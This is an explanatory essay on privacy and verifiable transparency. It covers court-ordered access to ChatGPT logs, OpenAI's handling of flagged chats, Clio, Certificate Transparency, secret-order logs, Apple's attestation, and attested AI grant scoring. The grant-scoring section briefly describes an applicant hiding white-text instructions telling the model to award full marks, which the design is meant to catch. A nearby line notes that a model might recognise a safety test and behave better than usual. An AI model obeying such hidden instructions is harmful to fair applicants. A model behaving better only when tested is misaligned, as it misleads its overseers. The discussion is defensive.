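| 5 January 2026 | Stein | Wang's November order stands |
| 9 March 2026 | Wang | OpenAI must hand over 88 million more |

### Keeping chats that users had deleted

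The newspapers suspected that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall were especially likely to delete the conversation. In January 2025, they asked Wang to make OpenAI keep everything. She refused, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted.

By May, OpenAI still had not said whether it would do so, and the newspapers argued that it was deleting a significant number of chats. In her *Order* of 13 May, Wang (2025) told OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" the data, even where a user had asked for it to be deleted or a privacy law might require deletion.

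One user objected that the order created a "nationwide mass surveillance program". Wang denied this, saying "the judiciary is not a law enforcement agency", according to *Judge denies creating “mass surveillance program” harming all ChatGPT users*. That is true, but police and other litigants can ask for records that exist because of a court order. Corynne McSherry, a lawyer at the EFF, warned that they would soon seek chat histories, as they already do search histories.

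At a hearing on 27 May, Wang tried to reassure users that the order was not permanent and that the data would stay out of public view, according to Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). A month later Stein upheld the order. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he found it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they are infringing copyright. Some probably do, but people also delete chats about their health or their marriage, and the order covered those too.

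The two sides agreed in the autumn to end the general duty to preserve chats. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep saving the output of certain accounts. Someone in Chicago who deleted a chat in June 2025 therefore could not assume it was gone.

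### The dispute over 20 million chats

OpenAI stores tens of billions of conversations in compressed form and must decompress them before it can search their text. The parties therefore agreed to use a sample. The newspapers first proposed 1.4 billion chats, then asked the court for 120 million, and finally accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million, which is at most about 0.1 per cent of the total.

In October 2025, OpenAI and the newspapers disagreed over how much of the sample the newspapers could see. The newspapers wanted all of it, but OpenAI wanted to run search terms and hand over only the chats that matched.

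OpenAI (2025) objected to Wang's November order, citing the newspapers' own estimate that between 0.001 and 0.006 per cent of chats were likely to involve their work. That is 200 to 1,200 chats in a sample of 20 million. The rest might include love letters, questions about immigration status or details of debts. OpenAI cited a 2010 appeal in which judges reversed an order to disclose thousands of wiretapped calls because the order was not limited to relevant calls. It also cited a case about a weight-loss app, in which the judge required search terms before anyone could see the chats of some 2,500 users.

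The newspapers could not get this evidence anywhere else, and they had reason not to let OpenAI, the company they were suing, select it. They also objected that negotiating search terms would reveal their lawyers' strategy. OpenAI replied that lawyers negotiate search terms all the time, which is a fair answer to the objection about strategy but not to the others.

Wang thought even chats containing none of the newspapers' text might be relevant to fair use. For example, if someone asks ChatGPT what happened in an election and then doesn't visit a news site, the answer may have replaced an article without copying any of it. A search for a newspaper's name would probably miss that chat.

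This is a good reason to look beyond the search results, but doing so does not obviously require 20 million chats. A random sample of 10,000 would be enough to estimate the share of chats about news to within about one percentage point. A neutral expert could have drawn that sample and run both sides' search terms on the rest. The newspapers would have seen far fewer private conversations, and OpenAI would not have controlled the selection.

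In her *Order* of 7 November, Wang wrote that OpenAI had failed to explain why two privacy safeguards were not enough: its own "exhaustive de-identification" of the chats, and a protective order, which limits who may see evidence and what they may do with it. She also pointed to a case in which Anthropic had to give music publishers a sample of five million records. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had offered to do so, and that the judge in that case had never had to weigh users' privacy.

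OpenAI then appealed to Stein but had to comply in the meantime, as MLex's *OpenAI must turn over 20m ChatGPT conversations, US magistrate judge reiterates* (2025) reports. Wang had also ordered OpenAI to give the same chats to the authors, according to the company's updated objection (2025).

Stein accepted that users had "sincere" privacy interests, but thought the smaller sample, the de-identification and the protective order protected them adequately. National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) reports that he distinguished the wiretap case because ChatGPT users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI. Users did choose to share their conversations with OpenAI, but not with The New York Times.

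Stein could overturn Wang's order only if it was clearly wrong or contrary to law, and he found it was neither, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* (Belanger, 2026) reports that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a judge to choose the method least burdensome to users, or to explain choosing another.

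### Why removing names may not hide the writer

De-identification removes names, addresses and similar details but leaves the rest of what a person wrote, and a few ordinary facts can be enough to identify someone. Suppose a chat reveals that the writer lives in a town of 10,000 people, teaches at its secondary school and has a child with a particular illness. If one resident in 200 teaches there and one in 500 has a child with that illness, and the two facts are unrelated, we would expect 10,000 × 1/200 × 1/500 = 0.1 residents to fit both. A neighbour who knows one person who fits can therefore be fairly sure who wrote the chat.

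OpenAI gave the example of AOL, an internet company that in 2006 published the searches of 650,000 users with numbers in place of names. Two New York Times reporters soon identified one of the users, a woman in Georgia. Her searches included landscapers in her town and several people with her surname.

A long chat can reveal more than a list of searches because people explain their situation in full sentences, paste in letters and CVs, and write in a recognisable style. But a short chat on its own might reveal almost nothing, whereas AOL had grouped each person's searches under one number, which made its users easier to identify.

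AOL also put its data on the internet, whereas the newspapers work under access controls. They can search the chats but cannot copy or print material that isn't directly relevant, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. The same page lists OpenAI's complaints about the newspapers at length but mentions no case of anyone identifying a user. The controls seem to be working so far, though they depend on every lawyer and expert with access obeying them.

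Thorough de-identification can also spoil the evidence. The newspapers allege that OpenAI made billions of redactions that hid the names of newspapers and journalists and made the chats hard to search, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs*. A journalist's name is personal information, but here it may also show whose article ChatGPT was copying.

### What the newspapers have gained

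OpenAI says it has complied with the order for 20 million chats. In March 2026 Wang ordered it to produce 88 million more. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes these chats as recently discovered. They date from before OpenAI added a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing copyrighted books and articles, so they may be better evidence of copying than later chats.

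The same order gave the newspapers parts of a journal kept by OpenAI's president, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The journal is a much better target for an inspection of OpenAI than the ChatGPT conversations, because it may reveal what the company's leaders knew and intended, and it exposes few people besides them.

Much of the remaining argument is about how OpenAI handled the evidence. The newspapers say it destroyed about a third of all conversation data in the month after The New York Times sued, while keeping data that could help its defence. In July 2026, they asked the court to punish OpenAI for hiding and destroying evidence and for misrepresenting how well it could search its data. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" and said the newspapers were trying to invade people's privacy. Moreno (2026) reports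 in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* that the company also opposed a penalty that could stop it from using the 20 million chats in its defence.

In early November 2026, the parties were still waiting for a ruling that could settle the fair use question without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The chats may still help hold OpenAI accountable for copying, but the users who wrote them have lost some privacy whichever side wins.

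### When OpenAI reads the chats itself

AI companies do not need a court order to examine their users' conversations. In *Helping people when they need it most*, a post from August 2025, OpenAI described its procedure for users who seem to be planning to hurt someone:

1. Software detects the conversation and sends it for review.
2. A small team of trained staff reads it and can ban the account.
3. If the reviewers see an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI may tell the police.

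At that time, OpenAI did not refer people at risk of harming themselves to the police, out of respect for their privacy. Anthropic's privacy rules in 2025 were broadly similar. Its staff could not read conversations by default, but could if a user agreed or if they needed to enforce the company's rules.

A mass shooting in Canada showed how important the third step is. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her account in June 2025 for violent content but had not told the police. It said the chats did not reach its threshold of an "imminent and credible risk", according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). After the ban, she opened a second account.

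Some employees had recommended alerting the authorities. The public learned of the ban only when *The Wall Street Journal* reported it 11 days after the shooting, according to Western Standard's *Tumbler Ridge shooter allegedly used ChatGPT to alter gun parts*. Sam Altman apologised in April, and OpenAI has since promised to better detect people who return after a ban and to change how it refers cases to the police, Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* reports. OpenAI says it would now refer an account like hers to the police, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Canada kiện OpenAI vì không báo cáo dấu hiệu vụ thảm sát*.

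A lower threshold for reporting users might prevent some attacks, but it will also send the police to more people who were venting or writing fiction. More than a billion people use OpenAI's models each week. If the company wrongly reported one in 100,000 of them, that would be 10,000 innocent people a week. To judge where the threshold should be, people outside OpenAI need to know how many cases its reviewers see and how often those reviewers are wrong.

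British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI for its policies and for Van Rootselaar's interactions with its applications. The company did not comply, and in September the commissioner ordered it to produce the documents. OpenAI is challenging that order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

Lawsuits have got further. The province and victims' families are suing OpenAI in California. The company asked the court to keep the chats sealed, but Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on 3 December 2026. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she allowed narrow redactions, including of instructions for making weapons. The plaintiffs must file largely unredacted versions of their complaints by 8 December, and the parties still have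 to propose redactions to the full chat logs.

OpenAI's appeal to privacy was much stronger in the New York copyright case than in the California case. In California, it cited the Canadian police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law, but neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it. Secrecy there would have protected the company at least as much as its user. The chats are also central to the California case, whereas nearly all the chats in the New York sample had nothing to do with the newspapers.

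### Checking the monitoring without reading the chats

OpenAI has published counts of government requests for user data and accounts of misuse it has stopped. The request counts don't address the question Tumbler Ridge raised, which is when the company should contact officials without being asked. A more useful report would show how many chats software flagged, how many staff read, and how many led to a ban or a call to the police.

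Outsiders could also test the system with invented conversations, by arrangement with the company so that nobody reported an invented threat to the police. This would show which threats the software missed, without exposing any real user. A log of which employee opened which chat, and why, could reveal staff who were prying, much as search logs exposed police officers who looked up former partners. Someone would still have to read some real chats to judge whether the reviewers' decisions were reasonable, but a few auditors bound to secrecy could do that with a small sample.

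Anthropic has tried to learn from conversations without having people read them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system in which its Claude models do most of the reading:

1. Claude summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details.
2. Software groups similar summaries together.
3. Claude writes a title and description for each group, and the system discards groups that are too small.
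4. Claude checks the descriptions for private information, and analysts browse what remains.

The researchers applied Clio to a million conversations and found that coding was the most common use. In a test on almost 20,000 invented conversations, it recovered the true mix of topics with 94 per cent accuracy. It also helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, which was detectable only from the pattern across conversations because each one looked harmless.

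Discarding small groups protects people with unusual problems, but it also keeps unusual dangers, such as one person planning a shooting, out of the published results. For safety investigations, Anthropic therefore uses a version whose results a few authorised staff can trace back to individual accounts. That version is a surveillance tool, though it is more selective than having employees browse through chats.

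Clio's privacy protection also has no mathematical guarantee, because it relies on Claude to find and remove personal details. Researchers at Google proposed a stricter alternative, Urania, in 2025. It uses differential privacy, which adds random noise so that any single conversation can have only a small effect on the published result. This makes the summary less accurate.

Both systems describe what users do but not how the company treats them. Anthropic or OpenAI could use the same technique on flagged chats, grouping them by subject and by what the reviewers decided. If the results showed reviewers often banning novelists and rarely referring people who named a target, outsiders could criticise the policy without knowing who the users were. They would still have to trust that the company had included every flagged chat, unless it proved this with cryptographic checks.

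## Public logs that anyone can check without reading private data

Cryptography can partly solve the problem of a company leaving flagged chats out of its published summaries. Someone can publish a short code for a large set of records, and outsiders can later check one record, or a fact about it, without reading the rest. Web browsers have relied on such a system for about a decade, and computer scientists have proposed similar systems for secret court orders and AI.

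### The certificates that vouch for websites

When someone opens their bank's website, the browser needs evidence that it has reached the bank's real site. The site sends a certificate, a digital document in which an organisation called a certification authority vouches for the site's identity. Browsers trust many authorities, so one careless or hacked authority can help an impostor pose as almost any site.

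In 2011, hackers broke into the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes this attack as the motive for Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that record certificates. Several independent organisations run the logs. Many browsers reject a certificate without signed receipts from at least two logs, so an authority can hardly avoid logging what it issues. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

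This is open inspection of the authorities, and it costs little privacy, because a website shows its certificate to every visitor anyway.

### How three hashes can check one record in eight

The logs use hashes so that people can detect when an operator has deleted an embarrassing entry. A hash is a short, fixed-length code that a computer calculates from data of any size. The same data always gives the same hash, and even the smallest change gives a completely different one. With a good method, nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash or work out an unknown file from its hash.

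Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, a technical standard for the logs, explain how to combine hashes into a structure called a Merkle tree. With eight certificates, the log does this:

1. It hashes each certificate, which gives H1 to H8.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair, which gives H12, H34, H56 and H78.
3. It does the same again, which gives H1234 and H5678.
4. It hashes those two together. The result is the root, which the log signs and publishes.

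Suppose that someone has certificate 3 and the root, and wants to know whether the certificate is in the log. The log sends three hashes: H4, H12 and H5678. The person hashes certificate 3 to get H3, then works up the tree:

| Step | Hashes combined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | H3 and H4 | H34 |
| 2 | H12 and H34 | H1234 |
| 3 | H1234 and H5678 | The root |

If the result matches the published root, the certificate is in the log, and the person has confirmed this without seeing any of the other seven certificates. To fake the proof, the log's operator would have to find different data with the same hash.

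Every extra hash in the proof doubles the number of entries it can cover. Three hashes are enough for 2³ = 8 entries, and twenty for 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. A common method produces 32-byte hashes, so a proof for a log of a million certificates takes up only 640 bytes.

A similar proof makes the log tamper-evident by showing whether anyone has changed earlier entries. Someone who saved the root when the log held only four certificates has H1234. Once the log holds eight, its operator supplies H5678, and hashing the two together should give the new root. If the operator had altered certificate 3 since then, H3, H34 and H1234 would all have changed, and the saved root would no longer produce the new one. Saved roots could have shown whether anyone had deleted the entries that disappeared between two copies of San Jose's Flock search log.

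A dishonest operator could still keep two versions of a log, showing one to a website's owner and the other to the people it wants to deceive. Each version would pass these tests on its own. Laurie and colleagues therefore say users must treat each log as a trusted party until they have a good way to compare what different people see. Requiring receipts from two logs makes this deception harder, since both operators would have to cheat.

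### What the logs revealed about Symantec

On 14 September 2015, Thawte, a certification authority owned by the security company Symantec, issued a preliminary certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) reports that Google found it in the logs. Google's Chrome browser had required logging for this type of certificate only since January.

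Symantec said that the certificate came from an internal test, and reported 23 test certificates it had issued without the domain owners' knowledge. Sleevi (2015) writes in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* that Google then found several more after a few minutes' work in the logs. Symantec checked again and found another 164, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. Its first report had covered less than 1 per cent of the total. Without the logs, outsiders would have had little reason to doubt the figure of 23.

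Browser makers could respond. Google blocked the google.com certificate, and Opera's *Misissued certificates* reports that Opera blocked the certificates issued in its name. Google also told Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016 onward and to undergo an outside security audit.

In January 2017, someone posted publicly about another set of questionable Symantec certificates. An investigation then found that Symantec had let several organisations issue certificates without proper oversight. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) describes this as a separate incident within a continuing pattern that had made the Chrome team lose confidence in Symantec. Chrome stopped accepting certificates from Symantec's old system in stages during 2018. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes the decision as a consensus among browser makers. Symantec, meanwhile,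 announced that it would sell its certificate business to DigiCert, another certificate authority.

Few overseers face such a severe penalty. A certificate authority has almost nothing to sell once browsers reject its certificates, whereas a New York job applicant who finds a worrying bias audit can only apply elsewhere. But Google had a lot of power in this case. It was a victim of the false certificates, ran one of the logs that recorded them, and decided what Chrome would accept. Public debate on mailing lists provided some check on that power, but website owners who disagreed with Google could not ignore Chrome.

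### Twelve certificates that Cloudflare missed

Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian authority called Fina issued twelve certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, the internet address of a Cloudflare service that helps millions of devices find websites. Fina said it had made a mistake during internal testing. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had used the certificates for an attack.

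Fina had put the certificates in the public logs, but Cloudflare did not notice them for more than 18 months, even though it runs a service that warns its customers about such certificates. Cloudflare explained that its system did not send alerts about certificates for numerical addresses, that it could not filter the large number of alerts well enough, and that it had not turned alerts on for all its own domains.

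Outsiders noticed the problem first, and a post on the technology forum Hacker News raised it on 1 September 2025. Cloudflare's staff mishandled two reports sent directly to the company. Cloudflare started investigating on 3 September, after *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025) described the certificates on a public mailing list. Microsoft was blocking the certificates by that evening.

Cloudflare was also lucky that Fina logged these certificates, because most software that uses Cloudflare's address service would have accepted them unlogged. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new kind of certificate with public logging built in. That would make it harder to leave certificates out of the logs, but somebody would still have to read the logs.

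### Checking court orders that nobody may read

Unlike a certificate, a surveillance order usually cannot appear in full in a public log, because a suspect who saw it would change their behaviour. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a public log designed for such orders. The paper deals mainly with ordinary American criminal investigations, in which a judge orders a technology company to give investigators a user's data. Courts often seal these orders and forbid the company to tell the user.

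Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, had warned that courts forget many sealed orders, so that temporary secrecy becomes permanent. Smith wanted each order to have a public cover sheet with basic facts such as the type of crime and the length of the seal. Frankle and colleagues wanted to let the public check more while giving away less. In their design, each participant posts something to the log:

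| Who posts | What the public sees | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | A commitment to the order, and the date its seal expires | The suspect and the contents of the order |
| Investigators | A commitment to their request, and a proof that it matches an order | Whose data they want |
| Company | A commitment to its reply, and a proof that it sent only what the order covered | The data |
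| Courts jointly | Totals, such as the number of orders | Each court's own figures |

A commitment fixes the text of an order without revealing it. The judge adds a long random string to the order, hashes the two together and posts the hash. Without the random string, a suspect could hash a guess, such as their own email address, and look for a match. When the order's seal expires, the judge releases the order and the string, and anyone can hash them to check that the result matches the log. If the judge substituted a milder order, the hash would be different. The public can also use the expiry date to know when to ask for an order that the court has forgotten.

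The proofs are "zero-knowledge", meaning they show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Investigators could prove, for example, that the email address in their request matches the one in the judge's order, without disclosing the address. If even linking the request to a particular order would reveal too much, they could prove that it matches one of the last 1,000 orders. In the researchers' tests, each proof was 287 bytes. Creating one took from a few seconds to a couple of minutes, and checking it took less than half a second.

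Such proofs could expose forged orders. In 2016, the authorities arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest. Under this system, the prosecutor could not have produced a valid proof, because no judge would have posted a matching order.

### Adding up numbers that stay secret

The courts could publish totals without telling one another their own figures. Each judge splits a number into random-looking shares that add up to it, and sends each share to a different appeals court. Suppose that one judge has issued 7 orders and another has issued 5:

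| | Court A | Court B | Court C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge's shares | 40 | −15 | −18 | 7 |
| Second judge's shares | 12 | 30 | −37 | 5 |
| Each court's total | 52 | 15 | −55 | 12 |

Each appeals court adds up the shares it received, and the three results give the true total of 12. No court learns that the judges' numbers were 7 and 5. The real design uses twelve regional appeals courts and random numbers from a much larger range. A judge's figure stays secret unless all twelve courts are compromised. In a simulation with 1,000 judges, the appeals courts' part of the calculation took less than 20 seconds. More complex calculations, such as counting the judges who issued more than ten orders for data from Google, could take tens of minutes, which is acceptable for a report that appears once or twice a year.

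Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that no technology can force people to log what they really do. If investigators asked for more than they had logged, the company would notice and could tell the judge. But if the company was helping them, both could post nothing or post matching false entries. In that case, the researchers rely on a trial judge to check that the evidence has a proper record. They suggest a similar system for the secret court that supervises US intelligence surveillance, but that court's records may stay sealed permanently and seldom reach a trial, so there would usually be no trial judge to make this check.

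Even a commitment can reveal information. In a district with little crime, a new entry from the local judge might warn a gang that an investigation has begun. The researchers suggest that judges could sign as an unnamed member of a larger group of courts. That protects the investigation but makes it harder for the public to see which judge approves the most surveillance.

### Apple's servers and remote attestation

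AI services raise a different problem, because a model has to read a user's request to answer it, and the company running the model could normally keep a copy. The company can promise not to, but users can't check. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes an attempt to make this promise checkable. An iPhone handles simple AI tasks itself and sends harder ones to special servers. Apple designed these servers to delete each request after answering it, and left out the tools that administrators would normally use to look inside a running server.

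The phone has to know that it is dealing with such a server and not with one that secretly keeps copies. It finds out through remote attestation, a method by which a machine proves what software it is running. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, explains the general procedure:

1. As the machine starts, its processor hashes the software that it loads. This hash is called a measurement.
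2. The person or device doing the checking sends a fresh random number, so that the machine cannot reuse an old answer.
3. The processor signs the measurement and the random number with a secret key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for.
4. The checker verifies the signature and the random number, and compares the measurement with a list of approved software.

Apple publishes the measurements of its server software in a tamper-evident log. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers running software listed in that log can read it. Phones would refuse to use a version that copied requests unless Apple added it to the log, which would leave permanent evidence for researchers to find.

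However, a phone might trust a version of the software for weeks before any outsider had examined it, because Apple promised to publish each version within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if an update came out. Apple also publishes the original source code for only some components, and the rest is harder to study.

Anyone may inspect these systems, but few people know how. Apple gives researchers tools to run the server software on their own Macs and offers rewards of up to $1 million for finding serious flaws (*Security research on Private Cloud Compute*). *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (Amir, 2026) reports one such payment. The case shows that software can pass attestation and still have a dangerous flaw, and that paying outsiders to look for flaws can work. Bentham's visitors had no comparable reward for finding abuse.

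Apple does not keep users' requests, so they avoid the danger that ChatGPT's users faced when a court ordered OpenAI to preserve their deleted chats. But it also leaves no evidence on the server. If OpenAI had run ChatGPT this way, the newspapers suing it could not have searched its conversations for copied articles, and its servers would have held no chat logs from the Tumbler Ridge killer for investigators to examine.

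### Who vouches for the hardware

Attestation relies on the chip's signature. Someone who stole the manufacturer's keys, or found a flaw in the chip's design, might make an untrustworthy server appear trustworthy. Bicakci thinks some governments may be able to do this, even though ordinary criminals cannot. Users therefore have to trust the company's chip supplier instead of its staff.

Apple originally designed both the servers' chips and their software, so a user who distrusted Apple still had to trust it as their designer. In June 2026, Apple announced that it was extending the system to Google's data centres, as Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026) reports. Those servers use hardware from Intel, NVIDIA and Google. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, at least two independent suppliers must vouch for any component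 that could leak users' data. This is an improvement because one dishonest supplier could not fake the attestation alone. Apple was still phasing in the full set of protections when it made the announcement.

A phone can't check whether somebody tampered with a server before it was switched on. Apple has an outside observer monitor its hardware checks and has commissioned an independent audit of how it sets up the servers. For this part of the system, the public again has to rely on inspectors the company chose.

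### Scoring grant applications with a hidden model

Bicakci applies attestation to a public agency that uses an AI model to help score research grant applications. The agency wants to hide the model and scoring rules, because applicants who knew them could tailor their proposals to the model instead of proposing good research. Applicants want to know that the agency scored the document they sent, using the rules it had approved.

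Bicakci's design would work as follows:

1. The agency publishes the hashes of its approved model, scoring rules and instructions in a public log, without publishing the contents.
2. It hashes each application as it arrives. It then converts the application to a standard form, removes hidden text, and hashes the result.
3. The model scores the application inside a sealed part of the processor, which even the computer's operator cannot read.
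4. The processor signs a bundle containing these hashes, the measurement of the model and rules, the score and the time.
5. The bundle goes into a tamper-evident log, and a panel of people makes the final decision.

Suppose an applicant gets a low score and suspects that the agency used different rules. The applicant's own copy of the application should give the same hash as the one in the bundle. An appeals board can then compare the measurement in the bundle with the one the agency published before the competition. If the agency had changed a single word of the rules, the two measurements would differ. If someone had raised a rival's score afterwards, the signature on the rival's bundle would no longer be valid.

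The second step also protects the agency from applicants. An applicant could use white text to hide an instruction for the model to award full marks. The system records what it removes, so an auditor can see the attempt and check that the agency did not delete something important.

Bicakci notes that attestation does not show that a score is fair. If the approved rules unfairly favour applicants from famous universities, every check will still succeed. An agency that keeps its own list of approved models has a conflict of interest, so he would prefer an independent body to keep it.

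The design has two further weaknesses. First, AI models can give different answers to the same question, so an agency could score an application five times and log only the result it preferred. The logged bundle would be genuine, but people checking the log couldn't tell that four others were missing. The sealed processor could prevent this by numbering the bundles, so that a missing number would reveal the omission. Second, the design doesn't show how much weight the panel gave to the score. The same weakness let New York employers avoid publishing audits of their hiring software.

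A zero-knowledge proof could in principle replace the trusted chip. But running a large language model takes far more computation than proving that two email addresses match, and Bicakci considers zero-knowledge proofs still far too slow for routine grant scoring.

Bicakci also describes earlier work that runs AI safety tests inside sealed processors. An outside evaluator could use this to prove that a particular model was run on a particular test and that nobody altered the result, without making the model public. The proof would not show whether the model had recognised the test and behaved better than usual.

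### Starting with the question

"Structured transparency" aims to reveal only the information needed to answer a particular question. It usually requires a more precise question than "is this company behaving well?" An auditor might ask how often OpenAI's reviewers break the company's rules on when to report a user to the police.

OpenAI could answer that without publishing any chats. Each day it could put a commitment to every flagged chat, and to the reviewers' decision, into a Merkle tree and publish the root. An auditor would later pick entries at random, and OpenAI would have to show the auditor the chats and decisions behind them. If reviewers had broken the rules in 1 per cent of cases, a random sample of 300 would have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent, chance of including at least one such case. The auditor would read 300 private conversations instead of many thousands. OpenAI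 could not replace an embarrassing one, because it would have published the root before it knew which entries the auditor would choose.

A company could still leave a chat out of the tree from the start. Certificate Transparency discourages omissions because browsers reject certificates without receipts. Flock could apply the same rule by having its database refuse to run a search until an outside log had issued a receipt for it. The police could ask for a receipt with every report from OpenAI, but that would not reveal dangerous users whom the company never reported. Auditors who test the system with invented threats could also ask for proof that each one is in the tree.

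None of this would show whether OpenAI's rules were sensible. If the Tumbler Ridge killer's chats really fell below the company's threshold for contacting the police, even a perfect cryptographic proof would have shown only that its reviewers followed the rules.
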